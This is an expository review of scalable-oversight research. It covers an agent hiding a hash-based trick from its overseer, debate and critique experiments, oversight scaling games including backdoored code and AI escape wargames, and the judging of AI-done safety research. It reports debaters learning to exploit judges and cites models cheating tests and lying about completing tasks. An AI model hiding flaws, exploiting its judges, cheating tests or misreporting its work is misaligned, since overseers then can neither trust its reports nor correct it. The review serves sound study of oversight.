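Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, states the problem formally. An agent produces an output *y*, whose true value to the overseer is *U*(*y*). The overseer can't observe this value directly, so it rewards the agent with its own estimate, *B*(*y*). Training pushes the agent to maximise *B*(*y*), which amounts to maximising *U*(*y*) only if the overseer's estimate is as good as any the agent could make from what it knows. The estimate can fall short even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing *y* that the overseer never had.

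Suppose the overseer asks for a random string of 256 ones and zeros. An honest agent tosses 256 coins. A dishonest one picks a secret number *x*, writes 111 in front of it, and feeds the result into SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits. The output looks as random as the coin tosses, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it.

The overseer may know exactly what to forbid: any string made by this recipe from a short *x*. But checking a string against that rule means finding *x*. If *x* is 100 bits long, it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and trying a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The overseer can't tell the two strings apart and has to reward them equally, so training gives the agent no reason to be honest.

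The dishonest agent could reveal *x* and immediately prove that its string breaks the rule, but the honest agent has no equally short proof that no such *x* exists. A commenter on Arbital's page contrasts this with a Sudoku puzzle in which the agent fills in only some of the squares. The overseer may not be able to tell whether those entries belong to a full solution, but the agent can show the rest of the grid, so it is easy to reward agents that justify their answers. With the string, the agent that has the short proof wants to hide it, because it shows that the agent's own work is bad. The commenter asks how an overseer can draw out such negative arguments.

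One answer is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking, including *x*, as well as its output. As Arbital points out, this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Another answer is to have a second system look for faults.

### The baseline of simple deference

Any such method has to be compared with simply accepting every answer. If a system's answers are right 75% of the time, an evaluator who accepts them all is also right 75% of the time, without understanding any of them. If the system is right 95% of the time, an evaluator who tries to catch its mistakes can easily be less accurate than one who accepts everything.

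An evaluator can be no more accurate than simple deference and still be more useful. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong, and an evaluator catches 60% of the wrong ones but mistakenly rejects 20% of the right ones. The evaluator judges 750 answers correctly (150 wrong ones and 600 right ones), which is the same 75% accuracy as approving everything. But only 100 of the 700 answers it approves are wrong, or 14%, instead of 25%. The difference is even larger in training, where deference gives every answer the same reward and so teaches the system nothing. A company that wants the best verdict on each question should check whether a method beats deference on accuracy, and one that wants a training signal should also check how well the method separates good answers from bad.

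### Critique and debate

In debate, a method from 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct, and a person or a weaker AI system judges. If one debater can see a flaw, it has a reason to point it out. The judge then only has to check the flaw, which is often easier than finding it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate with a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a solution. The critic decides whether it agrees, and both then argue for their positions over two rounds. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and nobody replies. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, because a program can check the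 answers to both.

The measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that accepted everything would get zero on the second score. The last two columns below show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
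|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Since the two conditions held or failed together, these five pairings can't show which matters more. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

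Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the pairings that improved, the rate of wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points. One critique was enough, since verdicts with and without the later rounds agreed at least 94% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, presumably because a judge already inclined to agree needs an objection more than another defence.

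These judges applied a criterion that someone else had set, such as whether a program passes its tests. But debates on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, exposed cases where the tests didn't match the written task, and Elasky and colleagues used them to build a corrected version of the benchmark. So a critic can help reveal a faulty criterion if someone who understands the purpose of the task reviews the objections.

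Suppose a critic objects to the advice about the knee because the chatbot never asked about the man's other medicines or his blood group. The checklist mentions neither. A judge who knows no medicine can't tell which objection should change the verdict. The critic can cite a leaflet that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the judge can look it up. But there is also some evidence that people with blood group O bleed more easily, and a critic trying to win could cite that too. Both facts are true and concern bleeding, so the judge needs a sense of how large each risk is to see that taking warfarin is a reason to withhold ibuprofen, while blood group hardly matters.

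In a debate, an opponent can name an omitted criterion, but the judge still has to recognise its importance. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could bring out a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they haven't tested it on such open-ended work.

A critic can't always find the flaw either. A second system that sees only the random-looking string can't recover *x* any better than the overseer can. It would need access to the first system's workings. A dishonest debater can also make a hundred-step argument with one wrong step, knowing that its opponent can't identify which step is wrong. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

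*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out rules for debate with a worst-case mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers problems that are stable enough, roughly meaning that small errors about individual steps don't overturn the conclusion. It also depends on the human judgements used to verify the debate. If the people making those judgements never consider, for example, a patient's other medicines, the proof doesn't guarantee that the debate will make up for the omission.

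Weak judges may do better when AI systems collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger sets of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges can verify a consensus more easily than they can referee a sophisticated argument, while strong judges learn from the conflict. That seems plausible, but a weak judge who relies on consensus has little protection if both systems make the same mistake.

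People may also respond to debate differently from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this contrast in its title and describes earlier work in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematical reasoning but taught them to exploit the judge. As in the worked example of optimisation pressure, a judge that is useful at first can become less useful once a system trains on its verdicts.

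### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's chances of success change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each with a guard and an adversary. In Debate, the guard is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program in which the adversary may have hidden a malicious function. In Wargames, the guard tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping the company that built it.

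The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A guard rated *G* beats an adversary rated *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), so a guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of games. They then related each model's rating in a game to its general ability, which they took from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and used this to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

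| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is hardly any evidence that a judge can use debate to oversee a system that far ahead, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right about 50% of the time. Debate's large apparent lead over the other games is also hard to interpret, because a guard who acted at random in those games would almost never win.

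More encouragingly, judges in most of the debates did better as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally difficult, so more able judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments. Separating the two explanations would require harder questions for more able judges.

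The estimates also cover oversight in stages, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that a guard has a 400-point advantage in a game over an adversary of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Against an adversary 400 points more able, a single guard wins 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each guard wins 76% of the time and both win 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance that every guard wins falls to 52%. Adding stages doesn't help when the game favours the adversary. If guards have no initial advantage, a single guard wins 9% of the time, and both guards in a two-stage setup win only 6% of the time.

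This arithmetic treats the stages as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages may not be, and a missing criterion shows why. If the first overseer never considers a patient's other medicines and its verdicts influence the second overseer, the second may well overlook them too. Each stage would then succeed by its own criteria, and the calculated chance of success would be high despite the omission. The games don't test for this risk, because their rules determine who has won.

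### Specialists who can only rule things out

Another approach works when no single evaluator can judge the whole answer. Suppose a patient has symptoms that could come from the heart, the lungs, the gut or the nerves. A cardiologist may not know the diagnosis but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgments like the cardiologist's.

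Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in that field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the answer. Otherwise the evaluator can rule out one option, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones because the specialist was chosen at random.

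Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and *q* the share of these questions on which it chose the excluded option. It can do this only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *A*. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). So *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options, a system that chose the excluded one 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which multiplies the share of times the system avoided the excluded option by *K* − 1 and then subtracts *K* − 2. In this example, that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, which is also 0.7.

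An exclusion is less informative than a known answer. To match the precision of 100 known answers, an evaluator needs 100 × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) exclusions. That is about 386 in the example, and 7,100 for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

The specialists also have to be right. If 5% of exclusions in the example ruled out the correct answer, *q* would rise to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13, and the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. Choosing specialists at random matters just as much. If specialists could choose their cases, they might answer only easy ones, such as a dermatologist ruling out skin disease as the cause of chest pain. An AI system would rarely choose that option, so *q* would be close to zero and the system would appear almost perfect.

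Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys of existing benchmarks, without involving specialists, so the results show how well the formula works when every exclusion is correct. On a medical exam, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured from the full answer key. On a broader exam the average was also close, but the three estimates behind it had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. The researchers also used the exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones.

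In this method the list of options serves as the criteria, and the right answer is assumed to be on it. The specialists' replies could still hint that something is missing. With four options and 1,000 questions, about 250 specialists should say that the answer is in their field. If only 200 did, perhaps a fifth of the questions had no right answer on the list, or perhaps the specialists were too quick to say no. Finding out which would take an evaluator who could look at whole cases, and the method is meant to work without one. Specialists may also miss flaws that involve more than one field. A rheumatologist might see nothing wrong with ibuprofen for a patient's knee, and a haematologist might see nothing wrong with warfarin for the same patient's clots, even though taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

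### Combining people with an AI assistant

An AI system that is more accurate than people overall may still be less accurate on some questions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, applied this idea at Google DeepMind to check whether 1,918 sentences from chatbot replies were true. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

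The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, so an evaluator who always deferred to it would get the same score. Individual people, recruited online without any test of their fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

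They then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and they did no worse than before when it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

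That beats simple deference by 3.6 points, a larger gain than most methods achieve. But the system sends people only the sentences the AI is unsure about. The figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 mistakes left in the combined system, or three-quarters, were in sentences the AI was confident about, so no person had a chance to catch them.

The benefit of assistance also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Routing by confidence still helped, giving 90.3% accuracy without any assistance.

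*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the model's outputs directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

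Experiments like these need a way to know who is right. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes the arrangement as a sandwich, in which the AI assistant is better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than human experts. The experts' verdicts serve as the truth. If a system surpassed the experts too, nobody could measure the improvement in the same way.

The raters also judged only whether a sentence was accurate. Every sentence in the reply about the knee could pass that test, and evidence about each one would not lead people to ask what else the man was taking.

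Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI systems on questions about human preferences, an advantage that doesn't depend on ability. It can help people identify a missing criterion, but only one about effects on people. The man with the sore knee can report that a warning frightened him, but he won't feel an interaction between two drugs until it has harmed him.

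### When research increases confidence in wrong answers

Evidence helped Google DeepMind's raters, but people who already know an AI system's answer may use evidence mainly to confirm it. Recchia and colleagues tested this with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants were likely to know these subjects.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept them all.

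Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, though these participants did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions from the model or pieced together useful information by questioning it in different ways. Contradictions are a good sign of error in a weak model, but a stronger one might be consistently wrong, or might hide its errors deliberately.

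In the second study, which gave people better conditions, researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI help. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, again no better than the 75% they would have scored by deferring to GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

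After doing their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, someone checking the advice about the knee could confirm the dose, the time limit and the warning signs, and feel surer each time that the advice was safe. Offering a later group $15 for each correct answer didn't remove the effect. Stating a view before seeing the model's answer, a common remedy for bias, didn't remove it either, perhaps because people who don't know the subject have little reason to defend their first guess.

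Ten other people answered the questions with no AI help and were right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two got about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that group, and two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answers pulls everyone's score towards the model's. That would help the weakest evaluators and might hold back the ones most likely to notice a mistake.

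An earlier, more hopeful experiment found that people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants working with the model may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This works better than always deferring as long as people can answer some questions the model can't, so the advantage shrinks as models improve.

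Hiding the system's answer until evaluators have finished their own research might preserve some independence, but evaluators can often guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator knows what the model will say, has usually found it right about other things, and may work for an organisation that wants the claim to be true.

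## Judging AI safety research, where criteria are unsettled

An evaluator who doesn't rely on a model's own report that it is aligned needs other evidence, most of which comes from AI safety research, the study of risks from AI systems and ways to reduce them. AI companies increasingly want AI systems to do this research, in case the risks grow faster than people alone can study them. Judging the results is unusually hard because nobody can directly measure what matters most, experienced researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing, and people might discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

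### From experiments to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan that resembles several published proposals. In this plan, a company starts with an AI agent that it has good reason to think isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). People and many copies of this agent study how to align the next, more capable agent, and combine their findings into a safety assessment. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

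Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents aren't scheming, because the research could look convincing and still be wrong. The plan would also fail if the agents sabotaged the research or if nobody found a way to align the next agent, but Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside.

A company can't give a very capable agent the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so researchers have to study substitutes. They test whether the agent answers honestly, deliberately train other models to misbehave and see which methods catch them, or look for signs of deception in the agent's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the agent's behaviour in real use. Research on making AI more capable rarely has this problem, because a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

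The next step, combining the evidence, can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose a company initially thinks a new agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and then receives ten reassuring papers. Each paper was certain to be reassuring if the agent isn't scheming, and had a 30% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would be reassuring about a scheming agent is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000.

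Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every paper would be reassuring whatever the agent was like. Each paper still has a 30% chance of misleading, but all ten would now mislead together about 10% of the time, so the risk is about 9%. An evaluator who checked the papers one by one would find no difference between the two cases.

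In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake lasted for decades but did little harm. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, however, a company may deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do this kind of research well the first time.

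The argument shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is. It also depends on how much more capable each agent is than the last. An error about a slightly more capable agent might do limited harm and serve as a warning, but the same error about a far more capable agent might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Specifying misalignment and testing for it

Someone has to specify what counts as misalignment before anyone can test an agent for it. An evaluator can succeed at either task and fail at the other. For example, the overseer who asked for a random string knew exactly which strings to forbid but had no practical way to recognise them.

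A test can be well designed but measure the wrong thing. Researchers define "scheming" differently, for example. Bowkis and colleagues include the covert, strategic pursuit of any hidden objective, while some other definitions cover only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An agent that secretly steers customers towards its developer's products but has no plans to gain power is scheming only by the broader definition. Two evaluators could agree on everything the agent did and intended but disagree about whether it was scheming, and more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement.

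Even the broad definition of scheming used by Bowkis and colleagues excludes isolated misbehaviour that matters. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such tasks in 29% of samples. A perfect test for scheming could therefore clear an agent that often cheats when it can't succeed. That might be acceptable if the company only wants to know whether the agent has a secret plan, but if it intends to rely on the agent's research reports, its assessment would also need a criterion covering isolated cheating and lying.

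The specification will also need revision as agents improve, because a more capable agent has more ways to misbehave. For example, theorists worry that an agent could deliberately influence its own training. A list of forbidden behaviours from a few years ago might not include this, and better tests for the listed behaviours wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

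People make mistakes in safety research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research could be harder to find:

- **Optimisation pressure:** Training on reviewers' approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** An agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check.
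- **Shared origins:** Copies of one agent have the same training, so their mistakes are more closely related than those of separate human researchers.
- **Volume:** Agents can produce much more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes connections between results harder to trace.
- **Arguments that people can't follow:** The best way to align a very capable system might rely on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

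These reasons aren't equally strong. Reviewers can learn to recognise unfamiliar mistakes once somebody has found a few. The scientists who overlooked invented citations in answers about their own papers did better with a list of common errors, and a list of typical mistakes by research agents might help too. A company can also limit the volume somewhat by asking for fewer papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent distil a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the agent instead picks the most important existing papers, reviewers have to trust its choice.

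Optimisation pressure is harder to counter because it adapts to whatever reviewers learn to catch. Reviewers can still catch many of current agents' errors fairly easily. That is reassuring about today's research, but it doesn't show that the same reviewers will catch later errors.

The problem gets worse when agents also write the criteria. At present, people usually choose a measure of success and agents try to improve it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures, while people judge the results much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every later project that optimised for it. To catch the flaw, people would have to understand what the measure was supposed to capture, while doing less and less of the research themselves.

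A company can't solve this just by training agents on human ratings, since the ratings contain the errors it wants to avoid. It could instead train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to judge the new tests, which nobody could do reliably in the first place.

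Debate and decomposition could make the judgements smaller but wouldn't remove them. Experts could still disagree about a smaller question, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the agent under assessment. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods can't satisfactorily combine the answers when their uncertainties overlap, as in the example of the ten papers.

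### Research that is easier to check

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful, partly because it divides research by how people evaluate it. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. Others resemble ordinary empirical science, in which people examine the method, repeat the experiment and test its predictions. Conceptual research, such as asking whether experiments on today's models are good evidence about much more powerful ones, is harder to evaluate because it depends mostly on argument and judgement, as philosophy does.

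Carlsmith is most optimistic about the empirical part. Scientists have long experience of evaluating experiments, and AI systems can help by repeating them and looking for faults. Progress there could also help with the conceptual part. For example, researchers could test methods of oversight on questions with known answers, and study whether models that behave well on tasks people can check also behave well on tasks people can't check. On this view, a company can get valuable help from AI systems before it is able to judge their philosophical arguments.

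The division seems right, but a single project often falls on both sides of it. Suppose an agent builds a lie detector for language models and reports that it catches 90% of lies. An evaluator can confirm the figure by rerunning the experiment. But a safety assessment also depends on whether the lies in the experiment resemble those a more capable model would tell, which is a conceptual question. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about red teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into misbehaving. Agents can do much of the work, but someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what happened.

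The practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments in which somebody knows the right answer. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or finished research projects whose results came out after an agent's training data ended. Such experiments could show which methods help a weak evaluator, but they would still leave a gap between the problems people have already solved and the ones they most need to solve.

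### How often safety researchers agree

A company that lets agents do safety research has to decide which of the agents' ideas to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models make that choice. They collected 93 research proposals by people at Anthropic and two other organisations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted them. After discarding some questions and adding some of their own, they had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

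Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher could revise their scores.

The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could use agreement between the pairs as a check. Two people who talk for an hour may agree more because one has persuaded the other. Persuasion is a less likely explanation if their revised views also match those of people outside the conversation. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, with 50% expected by chance.

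| | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Agreement across all judgements was 53% initially and fell slightly to 49% after discussion. Among confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%. Confident judgements may agree more after discussion because it shows people which of their opinions they can defend. But the 59% comes from 76 comparisons and the 68% from 65, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

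To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. The estimate may be slightly too low because the two proposals in a pair often answered different questions, and comparing them meant combining scores from different people, who may use the scale differently.

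The 77% applies only to choices that at least one researcher found clear. A company that asked a researcher to choose between two arbitrary proposals should expect a second researcher to agree closer to the original 53% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

AI models did worse on the 92 pairs, with accuracy ranging from about 41% to 60%. The best, Claude Fable 5, was the only one above the range that chance could explain, and only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

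Two weaknesses explain some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was supposed to answer, even though they had the same rubric as the researchers, which said not to focus on it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their predictions, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

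That second weakness resembles applying a checklist without asking what it is for. A proposal that closely answers its question can still be a poor use of four months' work, and a better one might show that the question was badly chosen. Giving models examples of the researchers' judgements didn't reliably help. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

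### Whether agreement measures correctness

TASTE counts a model as right when it agrees with a confident researcher, but nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. Agreement is stronger or weaker evidence of correctness depending on why people agree.

Suppose two researchers each pick the better of two proposals with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 68% of the time, *p* could be either 80% or 20%, because both values give 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Under these assumptions, moderate agreement is consistent with quite good judgement, but also with both researchers being usually wrong.

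Now suppose that the researchers follow the same fashion in 36% of cases and toss coins in the rest. They will again agree 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but if the fashion has nothing to do with quality, each of them will be right only half the time. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the agreement rate which situation is real.

The recorded discussions give some idea of what lay behind the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes:

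| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
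| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements. When discussion clears these up, the judgements are probably better as well as more alike. Other disagreements come from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work on future models. That question has a right answer, but nobody knows it yet, and two researchers might agree only because they learned from the same people. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme or one research centre. Disagreements about how much weight to give each criterion may have no right answer until somebody says what the research is for and how soon the company needs it.

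The experts who predicted the results of web page tests also agreed with each other far more than with the results, but their employers could run the tests to see which predictions were right. Running a safety project would show whether its experiment worked, but perhaps not whether the result made any future system safer.

This limits what a high score on TASTE could show. If the researchers' mistakes are independent, 77% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, because it would lose marks whenever it was right and the researcher was wrong. A model that scored 77% might have good judgement, or it might have learned what ten people tend to like. A low score is more informative. Other researchers can predict these researchers' preferences and most models can't, so those models could not yet stand in for a colleague's opinion.

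### Finding one planted flaw

One way to avoid relying on agreement is to take a sound experiment and damage it. The original then only has to be better than the damaged copy. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tampered ML*, using experiments from highly rated papers at three leading machine learning conferences. A language model reconstructed the plan of each experiment, then edited a copy to introduce a single flaw, such as allowing one method more tuning than its rival or using a measure that doesn't match the claim. The plans were typically about 1,050 words long, and the edits changed about 2% of the text.

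The researchers then removed pairs that several models had found easy, which left 1,858. A model had to pick the sounder plan twice, once with each plan shown first. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but declined to judge about 8% of the full set.

Models often identified the flaw but still chose the damaged plan. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each answer counted separately, but only 43% of the time when it had to be right in both orders. When it was right in only one order, its explanation had correctly identified the flaw in 92% of cases, as judged by another model. So its correct answers came from relevant knowledge rather than luck, but it didn't use that knowledge consistently.

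The explanations for wrong choices show what outweighed the flaw. Models treated extra detail as a sign of rigour, accepted a method because it was common in the field, or repeated the damaged plan's own justification. In one case, the model recognised that a plan leaked information the experiment should have withheld, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. A competent reviewer also values openness, but knows that disclosing a leak doesn't repair the experiment.

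KWBench, which tests whether models recognise the real problem in a professional task, left open whether a hint would have let the failing models succeed. Ebadian and colleagues tried hints on 896 of their harder pairs. Two models did better when they were told that one plan contained a flaw, and much better when they were also told what kind of flaw it was. Some of the improvement may have come from choosing pairs on which models had already failed, since a second attempt at those would tend to go better anyway. But that wouldn't explain why naming the kind of flaw helped more than saying there was one. The models seem to have lacked a sense of what to look for, as did AI judges that had to write their own rubrics.

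Reviewers usually see one plan at a time, with no undamaged copy beside it. When models scored each plan separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the damaged copy in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than when it compared plans side by side. Rubrics written for each experiment did not eliminate this drop. Real plans may also have several flaws that interact, so Ebadian and colleagues consider their accuracy figures optimistic.

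People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, with one person checking each pair. The researchers estimate from these verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a genuine and important flaw. The checkers accepted only 66% of the pairs that the three strongest models tested at that stage had all failed. For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but didn't think it had clearly made the experiment worse. So criteria can be unsettled even for a change to one detail of an ordinary experiment.

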